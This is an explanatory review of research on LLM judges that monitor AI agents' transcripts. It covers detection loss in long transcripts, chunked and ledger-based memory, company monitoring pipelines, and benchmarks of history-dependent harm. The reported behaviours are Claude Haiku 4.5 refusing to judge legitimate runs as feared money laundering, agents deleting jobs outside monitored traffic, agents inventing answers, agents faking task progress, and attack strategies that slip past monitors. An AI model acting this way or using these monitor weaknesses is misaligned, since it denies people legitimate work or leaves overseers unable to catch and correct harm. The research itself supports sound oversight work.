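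Martin and Roger also tried judging several times during the run. Each time, the judge reads everything from the start of the run up to the latest action, so a dangerous action is still recent when the judge first reads it. More frequent readings caught more but cost more. If n readings are evenly spaced and the last covers the finished transcript, together they cost (n + 1)/2 times as much as a single reading of the whole transcript. For a 500-step run, reading every 50 steps costs 5.5 times as much as reading once at the end. Each action is then at most 49 steps from the end of the text when the judge first reads it, or about 88,000 tokens if each step adds 1,800.

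Judging a transcript in separate chunks takes less compute because the judge reads each message only once, but each chunk leaves out the earlier history, such as a user's approval 200 steps before a deletion. Rereading from the start each time therefore works better when whether an action is harmful depends on what happened before it.

A remedy that takes less compute is to insert a reminder after each tool call, telling the judge what to look for. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler firewall cases, at least when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved its results on the very similar test with inserted commands, but not significantly on the firewall test. Training on invented company spending logs, where the task was to apply an approval policy, slightly improved results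 on the inserted-command test and worsened them on the firewall test.

### Results from other judges

In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives similar results for the judge it uses on its own staff's agents, which was also Opus 4.6. It tested the judge on 20 difficult transcripts, three times each:

| Transcript | Detection rate, answering directly | Detection rate, reasoning first |
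|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

Anthropic points out that the last row is less like its actual practice, which is to run the judge many times on each transcript. On another set, drawn from internal tests and real incidents, the judge that reasoned first caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 added tokens. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on the cases. These results aren't an independent replication, because Martin and Roger's work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme and used one of the same models.

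More independent evidence comes from *Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. It tested seven Claude models as judges of simulated runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. Each harmful run had a nearly identical harmless version, and the judges rated both from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Above 50,000 tokens, the average difference between the two ratings almost disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper treats as the state of the art. In long transcripts, judges not only overlooked harm but also became suspicious of harmless runs, sometimes rating them higher than the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run can't fix this, because it would flag those harmless runs first.

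The effect isn't universal. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven older models whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data, and gave them a second run and a rule for comparing the two. As the transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. Accuracy on short transcripts didn't predict which models would lose accuracy on long ones. When the models saw only one run, they did no better than chance at any length, because Xu had constructed the transcripts so that a single one contained no evidence either way. Xu's transcripts are artificial and far shorter than Martin and Roger's, but the results suggest that a company should test its own judge on transcripts as long as those it will judge.

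The MALT experiment and Martin and Roger's tests favour shorter or repeated readings when the harm is concentrated in a short stretch. Neither tested harm that is spread over a run, where cutting the transcript could separate the pieces of evidence. Yang and colleagues included one such case, in which the agent makes three transfers of $3,100 instead of a prohibited transfer of $9,500. Judges reading the whole transcript did badly on it, and became much worse at telling harmful runs from harmless ones as length increased. But one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to judge these runs at least 80% of the time at every length, often because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Yang and colleagues improved the results by having one model list the relevant facts for another to judge. They didn't test chunking, so it is still unclear how it would compare with a full reading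 for this kind of harm.

Developers have since released newer models, which may cope better with length. Anthropic itself has replaced Opus 4.6 for part of its own reviewing.

### How companies review transcripts afterwards

Anthropic uses two judges to review its staff's use of agents. The first reads a single response, including the agent's reasoning, without the earlier conversation. For most internal users of the most common agent software, it covers every response in which the agent reasoned at length. The second reads a response together with the history before it. It covers everything the first judge flags, 25% of the responses in the same software that contain consequential actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

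The second judge reads far more than a quarter of the consequential actions, because each reading includes the history. If the sampling is random and the history stays intact, an action followed by nine more consequential ones appears in at least one reading with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, that probability is about 2%.

After either judge flags a transcript, software filters out common false alarms, which removes 95% of the second judge's flags. Models then summarise what is left, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. To test the later stages, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from simulated attacks into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers' list. But in two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the later stages dropped both flags. Anthropic thinks this is because those stages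 focus on more catastrophic harms. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the system also found one strategy that the second judge almost never caught.

By August 2026, Anthropic had moved the second judge to a newer model, Opus 4.8, and kept the main sampling rates the same, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary also describes an incident that neither judge could have caught because it happened outside the monitored traffic. An employee's agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it has extended its review to most other internal uses of its frontier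 agents.

OpenAI has reported monitoring a larger share of its internal coding agents' traffic, 99.9%, with its most powerful models (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time). The judge sees everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Seeing the full transcript gives the judge the history it needs for state-dependent harm, but also exposes it to the weakness that Martin and Roger found in GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it judges each trajectory several times using different models, which may help if the models miss different things.

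*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says outsiders can't yet tell how well either system works. As far as GovAI knows, only these two companies have published anything about such reviews. OpenAI reports that its judge flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees may notice only the obvious ones. GovAI objects that Anthropic's figures show how often a judge flags a test attack, not how often the attack reaches a human reviewer. The risk report on Mythos Preview does include one figure for how often attacks reach a reviewer, the four transcripts out of five, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

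The difference matters because losses at each stage multiply. If a judge flags 90% of harmful runs, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful runs they read, then only about 65% of harmful runs lead to action. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of test attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. These figures would be more useful if companies also broke them down by transcript length.

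## Carrying information from one chunk to the next

A judge that reads each chunk separately loses the earlier history, while one that rereads the whole history costs more and misses more as the run gets longer. Giving the judge the current chunk and a short record of everything before it can avoid much of both problems. For a rule that sets a budget, the record can be the amount remaining. Other rules need different records, and for some harms nobody knows in advance what the record should contain.

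### When a short record is enough

Suppose software keeps a record m and updates it after each chunk, using only the old record and the new chunk cₖ:

mₖ = U(mₖ₋₁, cₖ).

The record is a sufficient summary for a rule if any two histories that produce the same record also get the same verdict under the rule, however the run continues. An error-free judge then reaches the same verdicts from the record and the current chunk as it would from the full transcript. If the condition fails, some continuation is acceptable after one history and a violation after another with the same record, so a judge working from the record can't get both right.

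Each record below is sufficient for a simple rule, provided the judge stops the run at the first violation:

| Record | Rule | Combining two records |
|---|---|---|
| Total dollars sent | Send at most $9,000 | Add them |
| Highest sensitivity of any data read | No outside email after reading confidential data | Take the higher |
| Whether the user has approved deletions | No deletion before approval | "Yes" if either is "yes" |
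| Set of facts disclosed about a person | Never disclose birth date, postcode and employer together | Take the union |

The last record lets a judge detect a combination harm. If a chatbot reveals someone's birth date in chunk 2, their postcode in chunk 5 and their employer in chunk 9, no single chunk breaks the rule, but the judge of chunk 9 has the first two facts from the record. Similarly, a list of files containing confidential data is enough for a judge to catch the emailed report.txt, however many harmless steps come in between.

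### Merging records made separately

Someone reviewing a finished run may want to process all its chunks in parallel and combine the results. *Hillview* (2019), a paper about a spreadsheet for very large datasets, defines a mergeable summary by two functions, one that summarises a dataset and one that combines two summaries. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) adds that merging must lose no accuracy compared with summarising all the data together. Averages alone don't meet this requirement, because if one chunk's payments average $100 and another's $300, the overall average could be anywhere in between. Recording each chunk's total and number of payments lets the reviewer calculate the overall average exactly.

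All four records in the table are mergeable, but the merged record doesn't always show whether the run broke the rule. The total and the set of facts do show this. For deletions, knowing that the run contains both an approval and a deletion isn't enough, because the rule depends on which came first.

Software can handle order by recording what each chunk would do to the state of the run. Under the deletion rule, a run has either no approval yet, an approval, or a violation. Take a chunk in which the agent deletes a file and then gets approval:

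| State before the chunk | State after the chunk |
|---|---|
| No approval yet | Violated |
| Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated |

Software can fill in this table without seeing any other chunk. To merge two neighbouring chunks, it looks up the first chunk's result in the second chunk's table. If the chunk before this one contained an approval and no deletions, a run that started with no approval moves to "approved" and stays there. If the two chunks were in the opposite order, the run would move to "violated".

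Order also matters when a run can receive refunds and its spending limit must hold throughout. Each chunk's record then needs two numbers, the net total and the highest running total reached within the chunk. Suppose the limit is $9,000. The first chunk spends $5,000, and the second spends another $5,000 before receiving a $3,000 refund. The run's net total is $7,000, but it broke the limit because its spending reached $5,000 + $5,000 = $10,000 before the refund.

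### How much memory a rule needs

The three states of the deletion rule and the moves between them form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. A rule can be checked with bounded memory exactly when a finite automaton can check it. Two histories belong to the same group if they get the same verdict however the run continues. By a classical theorem, the smallest automaton that checks the rule has one state for each group, and no finite automaton can check the rule if there are infinitely many groups.

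The deletion rule has just three groups, even though no judge can decide it by counting windows. A $9,000 limit in whole dollars needs 9,002 states, one for each total from $0 to $9,000 and one for overspending, and a computer can store the current state in 14 bits. If each approval allows one deletion and the agent may save unused approvals, the number saved can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can check the rule. In practice, though, an ordinary counter is enough.

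Software can also build automata from written rules. Linear temporal logic on finite traces is a formal language for rules such as "no deletion until an approval". *SpecGuard* (2026) explains, for conversations, that every formula in this logic translates into a finite automaton that reads one turn at a time. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, a logic of this kind can express "an alarm goes off within k steps", but a limit on the error rate over a rolling window needs either arithmetic or a finite encoding. For the last 100 replies, the encoding could be 100 yes-or-no entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest.

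Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, combine automata with counters and stored facts, such as the number of calls to a tool or the caller's identity. Their example is a refund policy that requires prior approval and caps the amount. The same automaton can block actions during a run and judge recordings afterwards. They prove that these two uses agree for safety properties if the agent's environment meets the policy's assumptions, meaning that a finished run fails exactly when some prefix had already failed irreparably. For a duty that the agent can still carry out later, such as answering a request, the verdict remains undecided until the run ends.

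### Rules about events that nobody logged

An automaton can only use what the log contains. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through existing software for checking temporal rules. Their general rules required approval before risky actions, such as deleting files, paying money or sending data outside. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one collection. In another, AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of the 123 harmless runs.

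These rates are weak evidence of the value of memory, because the recordings hardly ever contained approvals. This is a result of how the collections were designed. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment, just as a rule with no memory would. In τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks where users send about seven messages per run, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before an action that changed something.

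Memory helped when the log did contain the relevant facts. Kekatos and colleagues compared flagging every payment with flagging only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data. The narrower rule reduced flags on harmless banking runs from 11 of 25 to 6, but it also reduced the detection rate for successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. In a larger set of 700 harmless runs by many models, the narrower rule did not flag 75 runs that the broad one had flagged.

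### A policy function and its state vector

Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules that depend on history. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

whose output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. It has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far.
- s* is the proposed action and its input, but not its output, which doesn't exist yet.
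- Σ is a set of shared records about all the organisation's agents. The bank with separate advisory and trading agents needs these, because neither agent's own path shows what the other has read.

The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce any past decision from the same inputs.

Software keeps a state vector so that it doesn't have to reread the path before each action. The vector holds a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of the data accessed, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Updating these values takes the same time however long the run has been. Kaptein and colleagues call the vector a sufficient statistic, meaning it holds everything each policy needs from the past, and state that it is exact for all eight of their example policies.

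One of these policies requires approval before high-risk agents take external actions. It returns 1 if the proposed action is external and the path contains no human approval, and 0 otherwise. Another policy, meant to prevent leaks, applies when an action sends data outside. It returns the highest sensitivity level reached so far divided by the maximum level. An agent that has read level-3 data on a five-point scale scores 0.6 for every outside email from then on.

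The state vector keeps everything these policies use, but the policies are crude, so a summary that is sufficient for them can still leave out most of what matters about the harm. Under the first policy, a person who approves a lunch invitation also unlocks a later email containing customer records. Under the second, the score of 0.6 applies even if the email has nothing to do with the sensitive file. Kekatos and colleagues propose tying each payment approval to the exact recipient and amount, which means the record has to hold a list of approvals instead of a single yes or no.

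The software combines the policies by calculating the probability that the action violates at least one of them, treating the policies as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also leave open how much of a helper agent's record, beyond the highest sensitivity level and any information barriers involved, should pass back to the agent that delegated the task. Their paper reports no experiments. In the commercial system it describes, the scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates.

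### A ledger for a second model to judge

Yang and colleagues did test a written record, which they call a ledger. They took recorded payment tasks of about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and added harmless email and file searches until the longest exceeded 50,000. Each harmful run contained one of four violations, placed near the beginning, middle or end:

| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong address | The agent pays an address slightly different from the one requested |
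| Wrong person | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Split payment | The agent makes three $3,100 transfers instead of one prohibited $9,500 transfer |
| Broken restriction | The user allows payments only for a resort, but the agent uses money set aside for dining |

In the ledger method, one model reads the whole transcript and fills in a short form with fields such as the role named in the request, the person who holds that role and the person who was paid. A second model sees only this form and rates how suspicious the run is from 1 to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on runs above 50,000 tokens, the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless runs rose from about 0 with an ordinary judge to above 1.5 with the ledger for most violations. The ledger helped all seven Claude models detect broken restrictions, but the weakest,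 Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder cases.

The result for split payments was weaker. The neutral form prevented the refusals seen in ordinary judging, but it sometimes also removed the sign that anything was wrong. It listed each recipient and amount and counted the payments, but had no line for the total or any limit. Three payments of $3,100 can look like ordinary business, and the second model sometimes gave them low scores. Adding the total and the limit would probably have helped, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

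It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from using two stages. Each form was written for one known violation, while the ordinary judge had only general instructions to look for concerning behaviour. For every violation except split payments, the first model also had to give a pass or fail verdict, so it did much of the judging itself. Its instructions described the transcript as a synthetic test, which may have reduced refusals but wouldn't be true of a real run. Because the first model read the whole transcript at once, the experiment doesn't show how well a model can update a ledger chunk by chunk.

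### Letting a model choose what to remember

A model can learn which information to keep when nobody knows what to count. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built ShadowMem, which maintains a short text about possible risks. Before each action, a small language model updates this text using the latest step, then judges the action from the text alone.

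They tested it on runs where a user tried to reach a harmful result through a chain of ordinary-looking requests:

| Judge | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with memory | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, reading the raw history | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained version blocked everything. After training, the version with memory did better than the one that read the raw history, while using about half as many tokens. But the test had only 18 harmless tasks, so blocking one more would have lowered the score on them from 94.4% to 88.9%.

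Changes to the training show how a running summary loses evidence. When training penalized long text more heavily, 20.8% of harmful attempts succeeded because the model discarded details it later needed. When training rewarded each update only for its effect on the immediate verdict, 12.5% succeeded. The standard version also rewards effects on later verdicts, but multiplies the reward by 0.25 for each step of delay, so a verdict five steps later counts only about a thousandth as much. Raising this factor to 0.99 made results worse. The attacks lasted 3.4 turns on average, so it is unclear whether the memory would retain a weak clue for hundreds of steps.

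TRACE (Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression), designed by Hong and colleagues, waits until it has the whole trajectory, so it doesn't have to choose early what to keep. A language model called the Compressor reads the trajectory followed by 16 learned query vectors. Its outputs at those 16 positions form the summary, which consists of numbers instead of words. A second model, the Reader, receives both the full transcript and the summary and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. Training needs only one label per run.

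Hong and colleagues justify this with a probabilistic version of sufficiency. Suppose hidden risk factors Z determine how likely a run is to be unsafe. If the summary S gives the same probabilities for Z as the trajectory τ does, then

p(unsafe | τ) = p(unsafe | S).

If the two distributions of Z differ, the error in the probability of "unsafe" is at most their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The researchers didn't measure this distance, so the bound explains the idea but doesn't guarantee that the trained summary is good.

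TRACE had the highest accuracy on three safety benchmarks with all four base models tested. In a separate test on texts of increasing length, its safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while ShadowMem's fell from about 78% to 55%. The longest texts had just over 8,000 words, which is short for an agent's run. The test also put the most relevant paragraphs first, so a running memory had to retain that evidence through the rest of the text.

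The researchers also sorted cases by where the evidence lay and measured accuracy on each group:

| Evidence | ShadowMem | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| Delayed | 51.8% | 71.2% |
| Compositional | 49.6% | 69.5% |

TRACE's lead was largest for delayed and compositional evidence, which fits the explanation that running memories discard clues before their importance is clear. The summary also carries information specific to each run. When Hong and colleagues replaced a run's summary with one from another run of similar length and the same label, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 92.1% to 82.5%.

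However, the judge still has to read the transcript with TRACE, and the experiments capped transcripts at 32,000 tokens. To judge actions during a run, software would have to repeat the compression before each action. People can't read the 16 vectors, so an auditor can't check them for a missing fact the way they could check a ledger. One of TRACE's errors was to class a run as safe even though the agent, which the user had asked only to read an email, sent the user's flight details to a third party.

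### What a running total misses

A ledger that holds only the running total is enough to refuse the payments agent's third transfer, which would bring the total to $9,300. Payment software can keep this total exactly, so a language model doesn't have to track it.

Now suppose the agent pays the same $3,100 invoice in chunk 2 and again in chunk 5. The total is $6,200, just as if it had paid two different invoices, so the judge passes both payments. The total is enough to check the spending limit, but not the rule "pay each invoice once". The company could add invoice numbers to the ledger, but the ledger includes only what someone chose to record, so it still wouldn't reveal that the agent read suppliers' bank details in chunk 3 and emailed them to an outsider in chunk 8.

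Mistakes in a record also last longer than mistakes in a single verdict. If a language model maintains the ledger and overlooks the transfer in chunk 2, the total after chunk 9 appears to be $6,200 and the overspending goes undetected. Rewriting a summary after every chunk can also lose facts. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a needed fact, the chance that it remains after 50 rewrites is only about 61%. Adding new entries without rewriting old ones avoids this loss, and a step number beside each entry lets a reviewer check it against the transcript. But the list then grows with the run, and a judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate list, as some did with the split payments.

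## Testing whether judges see harm that no single step shows

Giving a judge the history of a run, or a summary of it, only helps if the judge uses it. To test whether it does, researchers need cases in which only the earlier steps distinguish a harmful run from a harmless one. These are hard to build because a judge can often get the right answer from other cues, such as a suspicious last step, the topic, or the length of the transcript.

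### Removing the easy clues

Suppose we want to test judges on the payments agent, which may send $9,000 per episode. We could write harmful runs with three $3,100 transfers and harmless runs with two. But a judge could then score perfectly by counting transfers, without adding up any amounts. A better test would use pairs like this one:

| Run | First transfer | Second transfer | Last transfer | Total |
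|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $3,100 | $3,100 | $3,100 | $9,300 |
| Harmless | $3,100 | $2,700 | $3,100 | $8,900 |

Both runs have three transfers and end with the same action. A judge that sees only the last transfer has to give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one right and one wrong. Across many pairs, the amounts should vary enough that some harmless runs contain larger single transfers than some harmful ones. Otherwise, a judge could do well just by flagging large transfers.

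### The same final action after two different histories

Cong and colleagues built LatentRiskBench from pairs of this kind, though without numerical limits. They wrote office workflows that complied with company policy, then edited the earlier steps so that the same final action broke the policy. In one pair, an agent fills in a review form for a marketing partner, and the final action in both versions is "submit form". The form contains only aggregate statistics in the harmless version but combines customers' identities with what they bought in the harmful one.

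The main set has 100 harmful runs, each with a harmless twin. The harmful runs cover four ways a run's history can matter, with 25 cases each: facts that become sensitive in combination, a wrong destination, a missing approval, and a task that has drifted from what the user asked for. Another 24 cases are controls in which the final action itself reveals the violation, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address.

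GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each final action twice. When it received only the action and the policies, it flagged 9 of the 100 state-dependent violations. When it also received the history and other information, and was told to work out the state of the workflow first, it flagged 96. It caught all 24 controls both times, so it didn't miss the other violations the first time simply because it was bad at applying the policies.

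The 9% detection rate from the action alone is no better than chance. Each harmless twin ends with the same action, so a judge that sees only that action should flag about 9% of the twins too. The judge with more information flagged only 6% of the twins. Four other models gave similar results, with detection rates of 7% to 13% from the action alone and 88% to 97% with the additional information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest detection rate but also flagged 18% of the twins.

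Cong and colleagues also measured how many violations existing guardrails would let through:

| Guardrail | State-dependent violations left | Violations left when the final action shows the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's classifier for harmful text) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Rules for single steps | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Rules that read the history | 0.92 | 0.50 |
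| Language-model judge | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| GuardAgent (a language-model agent that reasons about the trajectory) | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The rules that read the history let through 92% of the state-dependent violations because they didn't check what the history implied, such as whether an approval covered the final action. The language-model judge stopped a third of the violations. The paper describes it as judging the current action, but a judge that saw only that action would also have blocked about a third of the harmless twins. The guardrails rarely blocked the twins, so this judge presumably had other information too.

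### What the better judge had besides the history

Seeing the history may not explain the whole rise from 9% to 96%, because the better-informed judge also received the user's request and a set of company records, which included approvals, access permissions, and document sensitivity labels. A record showing that an update still lacks approval could be enough to decide a case without any of the earlier steps.

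The judge's instructions also listed what to look for, including accumulated content, destination, authorisation and whether the agent was still pursuing the user's goal. These closely match the four things the benchmark's designers altered. A company writing instructions for its own judge wouldn't know in advance which details would matter.

Some evidence suggests that the history is usually enough. Two people labelled 148 cases, and for the state-dependent ones they had the request, the history, the final action and the policies, but not the company records. The judge flagged 92% of the state-dependent cases that people considered harmful and passed 92% of those they considered harmless. If the records had been essential, people without them would have reached different verdicts much more often. But the paper states that a model reading the full history without first writing out the state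 did not close the gap. It gives no detection rate for that model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the history, the records or the instructions.

The results are also weak evidence of how common these violations are, because the designers chose cases that would look harmless from the action alone, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. They counted such cases in seven other agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, 42 of 301 harmful cases required the judge to work out the state. The share was below 4% in each of the other six benchmarks, and zero in four of them. A judge can therefore do very well on most older benchmarks without working out the state from the history.

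### Four weeks of a marketing agent's work

Cong and colleagues then applied the judge to four weeks of logs from a company's marketing agent. The agent completed 92% of its tasks. Its violation rate was 0.08 based on what actually happened, but 0.61 based on the final actions it proposed. A typical proposed violation was syncing a campaign draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform. By the paper's definitions, both rates are shares of risky runs, not of everything the agent did.

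The first of the two rates counts harm that occurred, while the second also includes actions that had not yet caused any, such as an unsent draft. To avoid counting mere suspicions, the researchers replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and kept only those that broke a fixed rule there. However, the replay started from the state the judge had inferred, so if the judge wrongly concluded that an approval was missing, the replay would have confirmed the mistake. The benchmark also developed from an earlier manual audit of the same kind of agent, so it isn't very surprising that the company's logs contained the violations the benchmark was designed to test.

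The check added a median of 0.43 seconds and $0.0028 per action, which is fast and cheap enough to run before every email or upload. It was run only on recorded logs, so it did not block any actions.

### When the length gives the answer away

Conversation length can be a misleading clue. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, an older dataset of 1,800 conversations, and found that all 750 gradual attacks had three user turns while all 1,050 other conversations had one. A program that counts turns can therefore classify the whole dataset perfectly.

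They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every harmful case ranks below every harmless one. Their simple formula, which combined changes of topic, accumulated disclosures and a decline in refusals, had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When they compared the same attacks with ordinary three-turn conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.083. The formula had mostly responded to changes of topic, which can't occur in a one-turn conversation and are common in longer harmless ones.

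GPT-4o-mini, reading the full conversations, scored 0.659 on CoSafe, far below the turn counter. This is partly due to another flaw in the dataset. Many of the one-turn conversations are direct requests for something harmful, and a judge that sensibly flags them loses points.

The same researchers built CRA-Bench around their definition of conversational risk accumulation. It removes the clue by giving every conversation eight user turns. Its first version has 600 harmful conversations, each paired with a harmless one on a matched topic. The simple formula scored 0.598 on this benchmark, barely above chance, while GPT-4o-mini scored 1.000 when it read whole conversations.

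That perfect score doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini needed the history, because the comparison doesn't include the same model reading one turn at a time. A single turn may be enough to reveal the harm in two attack types that the researchers added later. In one, the user surrounds a harmful request with long harmless questions. In the other, the user sets up a fictional character before asking for harmful content. Both types include an openly harmful request, so they test whether a judge can find it despite the distraction or the role-play.

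Matching the topics also left a shortcut in the cases where harmless facts add up to a profile of someone. The harmful conversations are about invented private people, while the harmless twins are about famous historical figures such as Marie Curie. A score based only on changes of topic had an AUROC of 0.000 on these cases, which means it was higher for every harmless conversation than for every harmful one. Reversing the score would separate the two groups perfectly without using any information about privacy. After GPT-4o-mini reworded the conversations, the AUROC rose to 0.313, so the shortcut became weaker but didn't disappear.

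The rewording also exposed memorisation by a small neural network. When trained on the original conversations, the network scored 0.993 on unseen ones made from the same templates, but it scored 0.829 when reworded templates were used for both training and testing. The researchers also left one attack type at a time out of the original training data and tested the network on that type. It scored 1.000 on conversations in which the user gradually wears down the model's refusals, but 0.447 on prohibited requests split into innocent-looking questions and 0.000 on conversations that build a profile of someone.

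Finally, Mishra and colleagues tested several judges on conversations written by people. They combined the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns:

| Judge | AUROC on generated conversations | AUROC on human-written conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |

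Llama Guard 3 did much worse on the human-written set while Qwen3Guard did not, and their scores on the generated conversations didn't predict this. The researchers' network scored 0.919 on the human-written set after training only on generated conversations. But with the alarm threshold chosen on generated data, it caught 20.7% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. A judge can rank conversations well and still miss most attacks if its threshold doesn't suit the new data. The human-written test also has no harmless twins, and its attacks and ordinary chats come from different sources, so differences in topic or style may have helped the judges tell them apart.

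### Delayed triggers

Other benchmarks vary when or why the harm occurs. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent trajectories averaging nine turns. Some have a delayed trigger, meaning that the agent makes harmful use of something established earlier in the run, such as a permission or a tool's output. In the safe version, the earlier context is the same, but the agent refuses or checks first.

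GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but its precision was 68.5%, so almost a third of the runs it flagged were safe. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 40%. The researchers rank judges by F1, which combines detection rate and precision, and GPT-5.4 had the highest at 76.7%.

This model caught 96% of the delayed triggers, compared with 84.6% of all unsafe trajectories, so delay wasn't its main difficulty. Some weaker judges did worse on delayed triggers than they did overall. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 10% of the delayed triggers and 33.5% of all unsafe trajectories. In these pairs, the agent's later behaviour also differs between the safe and unsafe versions, so a judge may recognise the harmful action when it happens without connecting it to the earlier permission.

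### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm through its own mistakes. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps, in which the user is honest and the tools work as described. In one, an agent tries to look up a hotel's address, gets an error, and gives the user an invented address. The most serious mistakes lead to mistaken payments or private notes sent to the wrong person.

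Most of the results come from 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic trajectories. A judge that flagged everything would be right 74.6% of the time, which is more often than any of the six specialised safety classifiers that the researchers tested. The best of those was right 73.3% of the time. The researchers therefore average the F1 scores for the safe and risky classes:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People trained on the guidelines |
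|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the whole run is safe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the exact type of mistake | 36.1 | 73.2 |

The last two rows give an ordinary F1 score for the steps. So a judge that is right about the whole run is often wrong about where the problem is, which matters if someone has to undo the damage.

Wang and colleagues also cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and mixed the shortened runs with partial safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored 64.4, and the best model scored only slightly higher. The two tests contain different proportions of safe runs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop in scores suggests that judges of finished runs rely partly on later consequences, which haven't happened yet when a judge has to decide whether to block an action.

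### More context with the wrong question

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared judges that read different amounts of a run. Their 248 runs average 7.9 steps. Of these, 80 are harmless, and the rest fail in one of two ways. In 81 runs, the agent starts normally and then drifts from the task, for example by reading files that the task doesn't require. In the other 87, it appears to make progress but leaves required work undone, relies on weak evidence, or continues after the task is finished. They call this second kind of failure pseudo-consistency.

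Judges had F1 scores near zero on pseudo-consistency whether they received one step, three steps or the full record. Their instructions came from general safety evaluations. Checking a figure again after the work is done isn't unsafe in the usual sense, so a judge instructed to look for danger has little reason to flag it, and the low scores may not mean that history doesn't help. Another system, designed to protect groups of agents, caught many of these failures but also flagged 96.6% of the harmless runs.

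He and colleagues built their own judge, which lists what the task requires and then tracks whether the agent has stayed within its role, goal and evidence. With either of two larger models, it scored above 93% on drift in all three kinds of task (desktop work, financial questions and hospital records) and flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. On pseudo-consistency, its scores ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The highest score was for desktop work, where a changed setting or saved file shows that the task is complete.

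They argue that where completion isn't visible, no judge with only the task and the history can reliably detect pseudo-consistency. That would follow if good and bad runs had identical records, but their records differ, so a more capable judge might do better. The experiments tried this method with only three models, all fairly small or old.

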